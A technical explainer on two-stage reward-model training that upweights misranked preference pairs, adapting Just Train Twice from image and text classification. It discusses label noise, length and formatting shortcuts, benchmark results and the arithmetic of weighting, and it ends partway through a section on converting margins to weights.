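# Upweighting misranked preference pairs in two-stage reward model training

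## Why does a reward model misrank pairs it was trained on?

Upweighting misranked preference pairs is a two-stage scheme for training reward models, which score responses in place of human judges when developers tune a chatbot. Developers first train an ordinary reward model and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data, giving those examples several times the weight. The idea comes from Just Train Twice, a method for image and text classifiers. Whether it suits reward models depends on why the first model got those examples wrong, and there is more than one possible reason.

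### From human comparisons to a score

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can choose between two answers. A reward model learns from such choices to give each answer a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used one to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Because this last step uses the score in place of human judgment, any feature that raises the score without improving the answer tends to become more common in the model's outputs.

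A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one recorded as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowd workers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The team dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. They did not select workers by the accuracy of their choices or expect them to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred replies containing dead links. OpenAI's contractors instead ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

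Some preference labels don't come from hired raters. Of the three open datasets that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Long Way to Go*, only WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, has labels from human annotators. In Stack, the chosen answer is the one with more upvotes on the StackExchange forums. For RLCD, researchers prompted a language model for a good reply and a poor one and labeled the first as preferred.

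### The margin and the loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For a preference pair, the margin *m* is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which converts the margin into a probability that a judge would make the recorded choice:

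P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

The loss on the pair is −log σ(*m*), where log is the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset.

| Margin *m* | Probability σ(*m*) | Loss −log σ(*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

A pair is misranked when its margin is negative, meaning the model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Swapping the two labels on a pair changes its loss by the size of the margin, so the losses at +2 and −2 differ by exactly 2. A pair that the model confidently ranks against its label therefore has a high loss, and one might expect training to correct such misrankings.

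A large model could probably memorise most of its labels given enough passes over the data, but developers stop well before that. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models tended to overfit after one. A pair seen once changes the model's weights only slightly, and thousands of other pairs change the same weights.

The remaining misranked pairs can be a large share of the data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices, shuffling the order of the examples each time. When they averaged the ten margins for each training pair, the average was below zero for about 25% of the pairs. Averaging removes much of the random variation between runs, so something about most of these pairs must consistently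 lead the models to disagree with the labels.

### How a margin ends up negative

One possible cause is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the recorded preference but isn't what makes a response better. The usual example is length. If longer responses win more often than they lose, a model can lower its average loss by adding a little to the score for every extra sentence, which is much easier than judging content. The shortcut helps on bias-aligned pairs, whose labels agree with it, but fails on bias-conflicting pairs, whose labels go against it, such as a pair in which the shorter response is the recorded choice.

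Surface features other than length can also correlate with the recorded choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also examined list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, using 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which several widely used reward models were trained. When only one response used list formatting, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A pair can therefore be bias-aligned for length and bias-conflicting for formatting. Length can also be more than a surface feature. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove length bias, but acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer and that some users ask for one.

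A reward model may also misrank a pair because the pair is mislabelled, meaning that careful judges would reverse its label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give an example of an incorrect preference in a pair about how to study efficiently for a test. The pair's average margin across their models is −5.86, which by the formula above corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the recorded choice.

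A disputed pair is one on which careful judges split, so neither label is simply wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of responses to someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response gives 356 words of considerations, which some readers want, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A sound pair is one whose label careful judges would uphold.

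Finally, the distinction may be too hard for the model. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work, with two replies written by people. In one, the writer admits to not knowing. The other explains the Electoral College at length but puts the number of electors at 270 (it is 538) and the votes needed to win at 250 (it is 270). The models scored the wrong explanation much higher. To rank the pair correctly on its merits, a model would need the correct numbers, and without them it has little basis for choosing except that one reply looks thorough. This was a test pair, and the replies in the training data were machine-written, but the example shows how missing knowledge and a shortcut can combine to produce an error.

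More often, a difficult pair ends up with a margin close to zero. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margins of training pairs over several passes and found that most stayed near zero. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give a typical example in which a user asks for help with a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. The pair's average margin is 0.0027. The sign of the margin is close to random for pairs like this, so a rule that selects every pair with a negative margin will include about half of them, alongside pairs with margins of −5.

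Shortcut failures and bad labels are not separate piles either. A short answer can be the recorded choice because it was better, or because a tired worker clicked on the wrong side. Consider a reward model that scores by length and nothing else:

| | Sound label | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen (bias-aligned) | Positive margin; the ranking is right | Positive margin; the error stays hidden |
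| Shorter response chosen (bias-conflicting) | Negative margin; a true counterexample to the shortcut | Negative margin; a false counterexample |

Such a model misranks both kinds of pair in the bottom row, and the margin doesn't distinguish between them. The model also never flags the mislabelled pairs in the top row, where padding misled both the annotator and the model.

Annotators also often disagree over length. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements by hand and found that differences in how much detail annotators preferred played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair.

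### Short answers win often, and judges often disagree

A misranked short answer is hard to interpret in preference data because bias-conflicting pairs are not rare and labels are not reliably correct.

The longer response is the recorded choice in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, according to Singhal and colleagues (2023). Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 58% for a test set drawn from Anthropic's data. Length therefore predicts the label only weakly. The exceptions, where the longer response was not chosen, make up roughly 37 to 44% of the data, which is too many for them to be a neglected minority or for all of them to be mistakes.

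Judges often disagree about which response is better. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed with Anthropic researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group of labellers 77.3%. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when asked for one overall preference, but on 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness.

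Recent figures are somewhat better, but the labels are still noisy. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators approached 80% agreement on 300 pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). For preferences they had first called slight, the rate was 58.6%. The sample is tiny, but if people contradict themselves this often, recruiting better annotators can only partly reduce the noise.

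Labels from language models are more consistent than human labels, but not necessarily more accurate. The three models tested in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. All three also tended to choose whichever response came second.

Some newer datasets show much higher agreement between annotators, partly because their makers removed judgements that disagreed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair. They kept the three judgements closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.890 on the remaining data. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation and got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.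 The annotators did not all use the same rating scale, so filtering cannot explain the whole gap, but it surely explains much of it.

We can roughly estimate the share of wrong labels from how often judges agree. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two judges each find it independently with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 72.6% then implies *p* ≈ 0.84, so about 16% of single-judge labels are wrong. Agreement of 80% implies 11%, and 63% implies about 25%. A perfect reward model would contradict every wrong label, so it would show a negative margin on about a tenth to a quarter of its training pairs.

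For Anthropic's data, the implied error rate of 25% equals the share of pairs that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found misranked, but the mislabeled and misranked pairs may not be the same ones. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer, and many don't. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators truly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, mostly over taste or unclear prompts. Comparing labels with another model's scores doesn't show which labels are wrong either. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a separate reward model over four open datasets, and it ranked only 70 to 80% of the pairs as recorded. The remaining 20 to 30% could be bad labels or errors by that model.

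When the recorded choice in a misranked pair is the shorter response, the right treatment depends on whether the label is correct. If it is, the pair is evidence against the length shortcut, and upweighting it should help the next model rely less on length. If the label is wrong, upweighting trains the next model towards the mistake, and it is more sensible to discount the pair, drop it or reverse its label. Researchers have drawn both conclusions about similar pairs. Singhal and colleagues attribute the most confidently misranked pairs overwhelmingly to models relying on length. Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat the pairs with the lowest margins as probable labelling errors and flip their labels.

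## How does Just Train Twice work, and what did it achieve where the groups were known?

In some image and text classification datasets, researchers know the shortcut and which examples contradict it, so they can check whether a model's errors are those counterexamples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) made this check when they introduced the two-stage scheme in *Just Train Twice* (JTT).

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, which a model has to classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Bird type and background together define four groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the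 background would have an average accuracy of 95% on these images, but it would get every bird in the last two groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, would be zero.

### Train, collect the errors, train again

JTT needs a class label for every training example but no group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs (passes over the data).
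2. Run this model on the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a separate final model on the new set, again in the ordinary way.
5. Try several values of T and λ, and keep the final model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set that does have group labels.

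If ℓ is the loss on one example, the final model minimises

λ · (sum of ℓ over E) + (sum of ℓ over all other examples)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The weights take only two values, so an example the first model barely got wrong gets the same weight as one it got badly wrong.

Step 1 stops early so that the network doesn't memorise its labels. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, note that large networks can reach zero training error on Waterbirds by memorising the minority images. The error set would then be empty. Early stopping works only if the model learns the shortcut before it learns anything that would correct it, and in 2021 this order of learning had been observed but had little theory behind it.

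LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved it for a small network on artificial data. The correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, and a third input, the shortcut, nearly always matches it. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. At the end of the training run they analyse, it is almost always right where the shortcut holds and almost always wrong where it fails. The proof assumes that examples where the shortcut fails are a vanishing share of the data and that every label is correct. Preference data meets neither assumption. They also give preliminary evidence that when such examples keep a constant share, the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

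In practice the stopping point matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and fell off on both sides. Their search settled on these values:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | T (epochs) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 1 | 50 |
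| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or say nothing about another? | Negation words | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 2 | 6 |

Dataset size mostly explains the gap in T. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds take about 4,500 training steps, while one epoch on CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, takes about 1,300. The spread in λ is harder to explain, and the method provides no way to predict the right value for a new dataset.

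### Results on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, and with three other methods.

CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) needs no group labels. It minimises the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest loss, and reselects those examples at every step.

Learning from Failure trains two models at the same time. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already fits well, which makes it rely on shortcuts even more than usual. In training the second model, an example gets more weight when the first model's loss on it is larger relative to the second's.

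Group DRO uses a group label on every training example and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. The other methods don't have these labels, so Liu and colleagues treat group DRO's performance as an upper bound on what they could expect from the others.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
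|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

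JTT beat ordinary training on the worst group in all four datasets, by 16.2 points on average, but lost 4.2 points of average accuracy. On average, it closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, though the share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well there as group DRO, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

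### What was in the error set

The training examples in these datasets have group labels, which JTT ignores but its developers used afterwards to examine the error set. For the group that ordinary training handled worst, they measured recall, the share of that group that landed in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that belonged to that group. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

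| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training data | Size of error set, as share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

The error set contains most of the worst group, but 81 to 98% of its examples come from other groups. MultiNLI, where JTT gained least, has by far the largest and least selective error set. It also has the lowest average accuracy of the four tasks, so many of the errors probably have little to do with negation words. The share of examples in its error set is close to the 25% of pairs that reward models misranked in Anthropic's data.

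For Waterbirds, the published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the whole error set, which held roughly 257 images:

| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of training data | Share after upweighting (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
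| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

Upweighting these few images makes the background a much weaker clue to the type of bird. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and under 2% of those on land are waterbirds. In the reweighted data, the figures are about 68% and 56%, so a model that uses only the background can barely do better than one that always predicts "waterbird".

More than half of the error set consists of birds on their usual background, however. Garg and colleagues derive what the share of counterexamples should be if errors came from the shortcut alone. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction ρ of the data, and the model's prediction departs from the shortcut on a small random fraction ε. Then

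share of counterexamples among errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this gives 72%. The actual share in the reconstruction above is about 46%.

The likely reason is a second imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an undertrained model tends to predict "landbird" and misclassifies some waterbirds even on water. The same happened on CelebA, where blond women make up about three quarters of the error set even though the gender shortcut works for them. Nearly all the comments in the CivilComments error set are toxic, whichever demographic group they mention.

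These extra examples helped. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the group labels to upweight only the true counterexamples, it reached just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. A good part of JTT's success therefore came from correcting the balance between classes. Preference pairs have no such imbalance to correct, since either response can come first and neither order is a rare class.

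### Does it matter which examples are in the set?

Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group and trained the final model again. Worst-group accuracy dropped only from 86.7% to 86%. They conclude that the mix of groups matters rather than the particular examples. On this reading, the identification model's errors are useful because they roughly indicate group membership, not because misclassified examples are especially instructive.

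The swap is a weak test for waterbirds on land, the group that matters most. About 49 of the 56 images in that group were already in the error set, so random replacements would mostly have been the same photographs. The swap is more informative for waterbirds on water, where the error set held only about one image in eight.

In a coarser version of the swap, the replacements only had to match the original images on whether the background suited the bird. Replacing the images with matching backgrounds did lower worst-group accuracy significantly. This fits the same explanation, because a random image with a matching background is usually a landbird on land, so the rare class loses its extra weight. Replacing the counterexamples with random counterexamples made only a slight difference.

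All four benchmarks have mostly clean labels. In Waterbirds, the label follows from the bird's species and the dataset's makers chose the backgrounds, so when the model disagrees with a label, the model is nearly always wrong. Toxicity labels leave more room for disagreement, but even there wrong labels are not the main source of errors. When labels are clean, the members of a group are interchangeable, and randomly swapping one for another does little harm. If a fifth of a group's labels were wrong, the choice of which examples to repeat a hundred times in training would matter a great deal.

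Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set while the final model was training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs, and 72.1% with one every 20 epochs, which is no better than ordinary training. They conclude from this that the set should stay fixed, and suggest it as one reason why CVaR DRO, which changes its selection at every step, does so poorly. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the examples CVaR DRO selected varied between 1% and 10%, while its share of JTT's error set stayed at 19%. But updating every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%, as good as the fixed set or slightly better.

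### Choosing the settings takes group labels

JTT doesn't use group labels in training, but it depends on them to choose T, λ and the amount of regularisation. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues list 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training on the same datasets, so JTT tuned this way seems to be no better than ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy also fell sharply for CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker regularisation and longer training, which let a network memorise its exceptions.

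The method can work with few group labels. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 images gave 86.9%, as good as the full set of about 1,200, but half as many gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labelling even a hundred examples by group requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because its birds are split evenly between the two backgrounds. A validation set held out from the training data would contain the same shortcut and very few counterexamples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated that situation for several other correction methods and found that model selection became unreliable. Having many groups also complicates model selection. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image benchmark, selecting models by the average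 of the three worst groups worked better than selecting by the single worst group when there were many groups. In the most varied setting, plain accuracy was a slightly better guide to performance on the worst group than worst-group accuracy itself.

Later methods mostly still depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses these labels to select the final model for every method it compares, including those designed to work without them.

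### Later tests and successors

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct re-test in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They built versions of four datasets in which a shortcut held for 95% of the examples in one half and 80% in the other, then tested on data without the shortcut. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Without group labels for tuning, JTT scored much higher than ordinary training on handwritten digits (0.925 against 0.792), about the same on CelebA and chest X-rays, and slightly lower on online comments (0.786 against 0.805).

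With validation groups defined by class and shortcut, JTT reached 0.831 on the comments and 0.791 on the X-rays, where ordinary training reached 0.740. But when Alloula and colleagues split these groups further by the patient's sex, the X-ray result fell to 0.682, well below ordinary training.

Other medical results are also mixed. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), JTT's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, was 60.4%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. Garg and colleagues got an AUC of 0.892 with JTT on photographs of skin lesions, compared with 0.957 with ordinary training. On a set of handwritten digits in which one digit was rare, worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with JTT and 93.9% with ordinary training.

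*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports a stronger version of ordinary training, the baseline for reweighting methods. It raises worst-group accuracy on most of nine benchmarks, in one case from 41.7% to 75.6%. Some of the advantage that reweighting methods showed in 2021 may reflect how little effort had gone into the baseline.

Deep feature reweighting, a rival to JTT, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set of data in which the shortcut doesn't hold. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains the reasoning that ordinary training already learns the features that matter, and only the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, the method reaches 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, five to six points above JTT. It can also help when the training data contain no counterexamples, a case in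 which JTT and group DRO have nothing to upweight, as *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) points out.

Most successors keep the two stages and try to improve the first. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, had warned that if the first stage fails, its errors carry over to the second. XRM, one of the methods Garg and colleagues review, trains twin networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the half it has not seen. This removes the danger of memorisation, and with it much of the need to stop training at the right moment.

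Garg and colleagues' own method sends misclassified examples to a separate branch of the network, and it reaches 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels, even for validation. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the error set with a ranking of training examples by how much closer each one lies to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and they split the ranking at the median. Their method reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, although it uses the validation set's group labels both to fit the final layer and to choose between models.

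Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also use the first model's mistakes but weight them differently. They multiply the loss on each misclassified example by the model's uncertainty about it, so an example the model got wrong with great confidence gets very little weight, whereas JTT would repeat it up to a hundred times.

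## How is the scheme carried over to preference pairs?

Just Train Twice needs little change to work on a reward model. A classifier's error is a wrong class, and a reward model's error is a negative margin. The procedure becomes:

1. Train an identification model on all the preference pairs with the usual loss, and stop early.
2. Use it to compute the margin of every training pair. The pairs with negative margins form the error set.
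3. Give each pair *i* a weight *wᵢ*, equal to λ if the pair is in the error set and 1 if it isn't.
4. Train a final model, starting afresh rather than from the identification model, to minimise the weighted loss below.
5. Try several stopping points and values of λ, and keep the final model that does best on validation pairs where the shortcut points to the wrong response.

Weighted loss = Σ *wᵢ* · [−log σ(*mᵢ*)] / Σ *wᵢ*

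Here *mᵢ* is the final model's own margin, which changes throughout training, while *wᵢ* stays as the identification model set it.

Dividing by the total weight means that upweighting some pairs also downweights the rest. Suppose the first model misranks 25% of the pairs and λ is 5, the middle of the range that Liu and colleagues tried on text. Each misranked pair then counts 2.5 times as much as in ordinary training, and every other pair counts half as much. Together, the misranked pairs carry 62.5% of the weight.

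Step 5 takes little work if the shortcut is length, because a word count is enough to identify the validation pairs that conflict with it. If the shortcut is flattery or vagueness, someone has to judge the responses.

### One pair through both stages

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response names Canberra in 10 words. The rejected response is 210 words long and discusses the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne before naming Canberra. A toy reward model takes two inputs, quality (4 for the short response and 2 for the padded one) and length in hundreds of words (0.1 and 2.1).

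The identification model has learned to score responses as 0.5 × quality + 1.5 × length. The short answer gets 2.15 and the padded one 4.15, so the margin is −2. The model gives the recorded choice a 12% probability, and the pair enters the error set with a weight of 5.

The final model starts with both coefficients at zero. This pair pushes the quality coefficient up and the length coefficient down, five times as hard as it would with a weight of 1. If the model ends up with 1.0 × quality + 0.5 × length, the scores become 4.05 and 3.05, the margin is +1, and the probability of the recorded choice is 73%.

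Now suppose the label is wrong, and the short answer has quality 2 and the long one has quality 4. The identification model's margin is −4, so this pair also gets a weight of 5. It again pushes down the length coefficient, but it also pushes down the quality coefficient.

### The loss already favours misranked pairs

A pair's influence on training depends on the slope of its loss. The slope of −log σ(*m*) with respect to the margin *m* is −σ(−*m*), so the pair's upward effect on the margin grows with σ(−*m*), the probability that the model gives to the unrecorded outcome. Ordinary training therefore already gives misranked pairs more influence, and λ multiplies that influence.

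| Final model's margin | Push with weight 1 | Push with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.596 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.500 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 4.404 |

Before upweighting, the loss gradient with respect to the reward margin is 7.4 times as large for a pair with a margin of −2 as for a pair with a margin of +2. If only the misranked pair is in the error set, λ = 5 raises the ratio to 37.

Without upweighting, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its reward margin never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The mislabelled pair about studying for a test has a margin of −5.86, but its gradient is only 13% larger than that of a pair at −2. Upweighting raises this limit to λ. A pair from the error set also keeps a large gradient after the final model has corrected its ranking. At a margin of +2, its gradient is still larger than that of an ordinary pair at zero.

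Even the built-in push may be too strong for some pairs. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example of two pairs of solutions to an optimisation problem. The model gives the correct preference a probability of 50% in one pair and 8% in the other. The push from the second pair is nearly twice as strong, although its two solutions are almost equally good. In such problems, a program can calculate how good each solution is and weight the pair by the difference. For chatbot responses, the nearest equivalent is to ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

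### Groups without classes

Preference pairs have no rare class to upweight, because swapping the two responses flips both the label and the sign of the score difference, which leaves the loss unchanged.

The groups also differ from those in Waterbirds, which has four. With one binary shortcut, preference pairs form only two groups, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. With *k* shortcuts they form 2^*k* groups, so three shortcuts (length, list formatting and flattery) make eight groups, and ten make 1,024. If the 77,012 pairs in one version of the Skywork collection were spread evenly over 1,024 groups, each group would have about 75 pairs.

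The two responses may also match on a feature. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes such pairs. Its makers rewrote correct and incorrect responses in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and paired every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs, the styles match in "Normal" pairs, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in "Hard" pairs.

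The error set can be misleading when the identification model relies on several shortcuts at once, such as favoring both long responses and bulleted lists. If a short chosen response contains a list, the model may rank it correctly because of the list, and the pair never enters the error set. If length outweighs the list, the pair enters the error set, and upweighting it trains the final model to rely less on length but more on lists.

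### Choosing the identification model

Liu and colleagues stopped their first model after two epochs on text. Most reward models train for only one epoch, so stopping early would mean stopping partway through the first pass. Some pairs would get their margins from a model that had not been trained on them.

Training for longer can hide the pairs the scheme is meant to find, because the model can memorise them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. The models tended to predict the choice even for held-out pairs when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, but they relied much more on having seen the pair when the chosen response was simpler. In one dataset, the most heavily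 memorised pairs had brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data and scoring each part with a model trained on the other parts. With two halves, this takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run, but each model learns from only half the pairs. Cross-fitting should find more bias-conflicting pairs, but also more mislabelled ones, because a model can memorise a wrong label in its training data as easily as a surprising correct one.

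A small identification model saves money, and its results may carry over to larger ones. Verhoeven and colleagues used one-billion-parameter models, and a larger model from the same family gave strongly correlated results. Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed weights for training pairs on a 9-billion-parameter model, and the same weights also reduced bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. But a small model has learned less, so its error set will probably contain more pairs that were too hard for it.

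If length is the only concern, the first stage needs no training. A rule that always prefers the longer response misranks every pair in which the shorter one was chosen. But λ then has to be small. If longer responses win 60% of the time, λ = 1.5 removes the correlation between length and preference. With λ = 5, shorter responses win 77% of the weighted comparisons, and the final model learns to prefer shorter responses instead.

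Wang, Donoway and Murfet saw this kind of overshoot when they reweighted pairs by length alone. Their model became more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it lost much more accuracy on a second benchmark than it did with their full method. The full method's weights correlated only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23), so length is a poor guide to which pairs need more weight. Zhao and colleagues also build a separate model of length bias, but use it more gently. They fit it to predict rewards from length, then penalise the reward model for correlating with its predictions.

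Another option is to make the first model more biased on purpose, as Learning from Failure does. If *p* is the probability the first model gives the recorded choice, its loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *q* is between 0 and 1. For a preference pair, the push becomes *p*^*q* · σ(−*m*), and the factor *p*^*q* shrinks as *p* falls. At *q* = 0.5, a pair at −2 pushes only 2.7 times as hard as a pair at +2, compared with 7.4 times without that factor. Training therefore puts less weight on exceptions. Zhang and Sabuncu introduced this loss in 2018 for training on data with wrong labels. A first model that doesn't learn exceptions won't learn wrong labels either, so both would end up in the error set.

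Averaging margins over an ensemble of models removes many pairs that a single model misranked by chance. It can't show whether the models all misrank a pair because they share a shortcut or because the label is wrong. *Command A* (2025) describes a more cautious use of ensembles. Cohere trained its reward model in two stages and kept about 350,000 high-quality pairs for the second, some of them labelled by ensembles. When an ensemble's label contradicted the human one, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. JTT would instead give such a pair extra weight.

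### From margins to weights

A cut-off at zero lets in many pairs that the model scores almost equally. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) shows that such pairs can be of little use. Its developers trained a model to rank products in search results, using the same pairwise loss, and sent the pairs with the smallest margins to a panel of judges. As the model improved, the share of these pairs that the judges gave a clear, agreed label fell from 26% to 6%. The rest were increasingly two good products or two bad ones, which the judges called ties.

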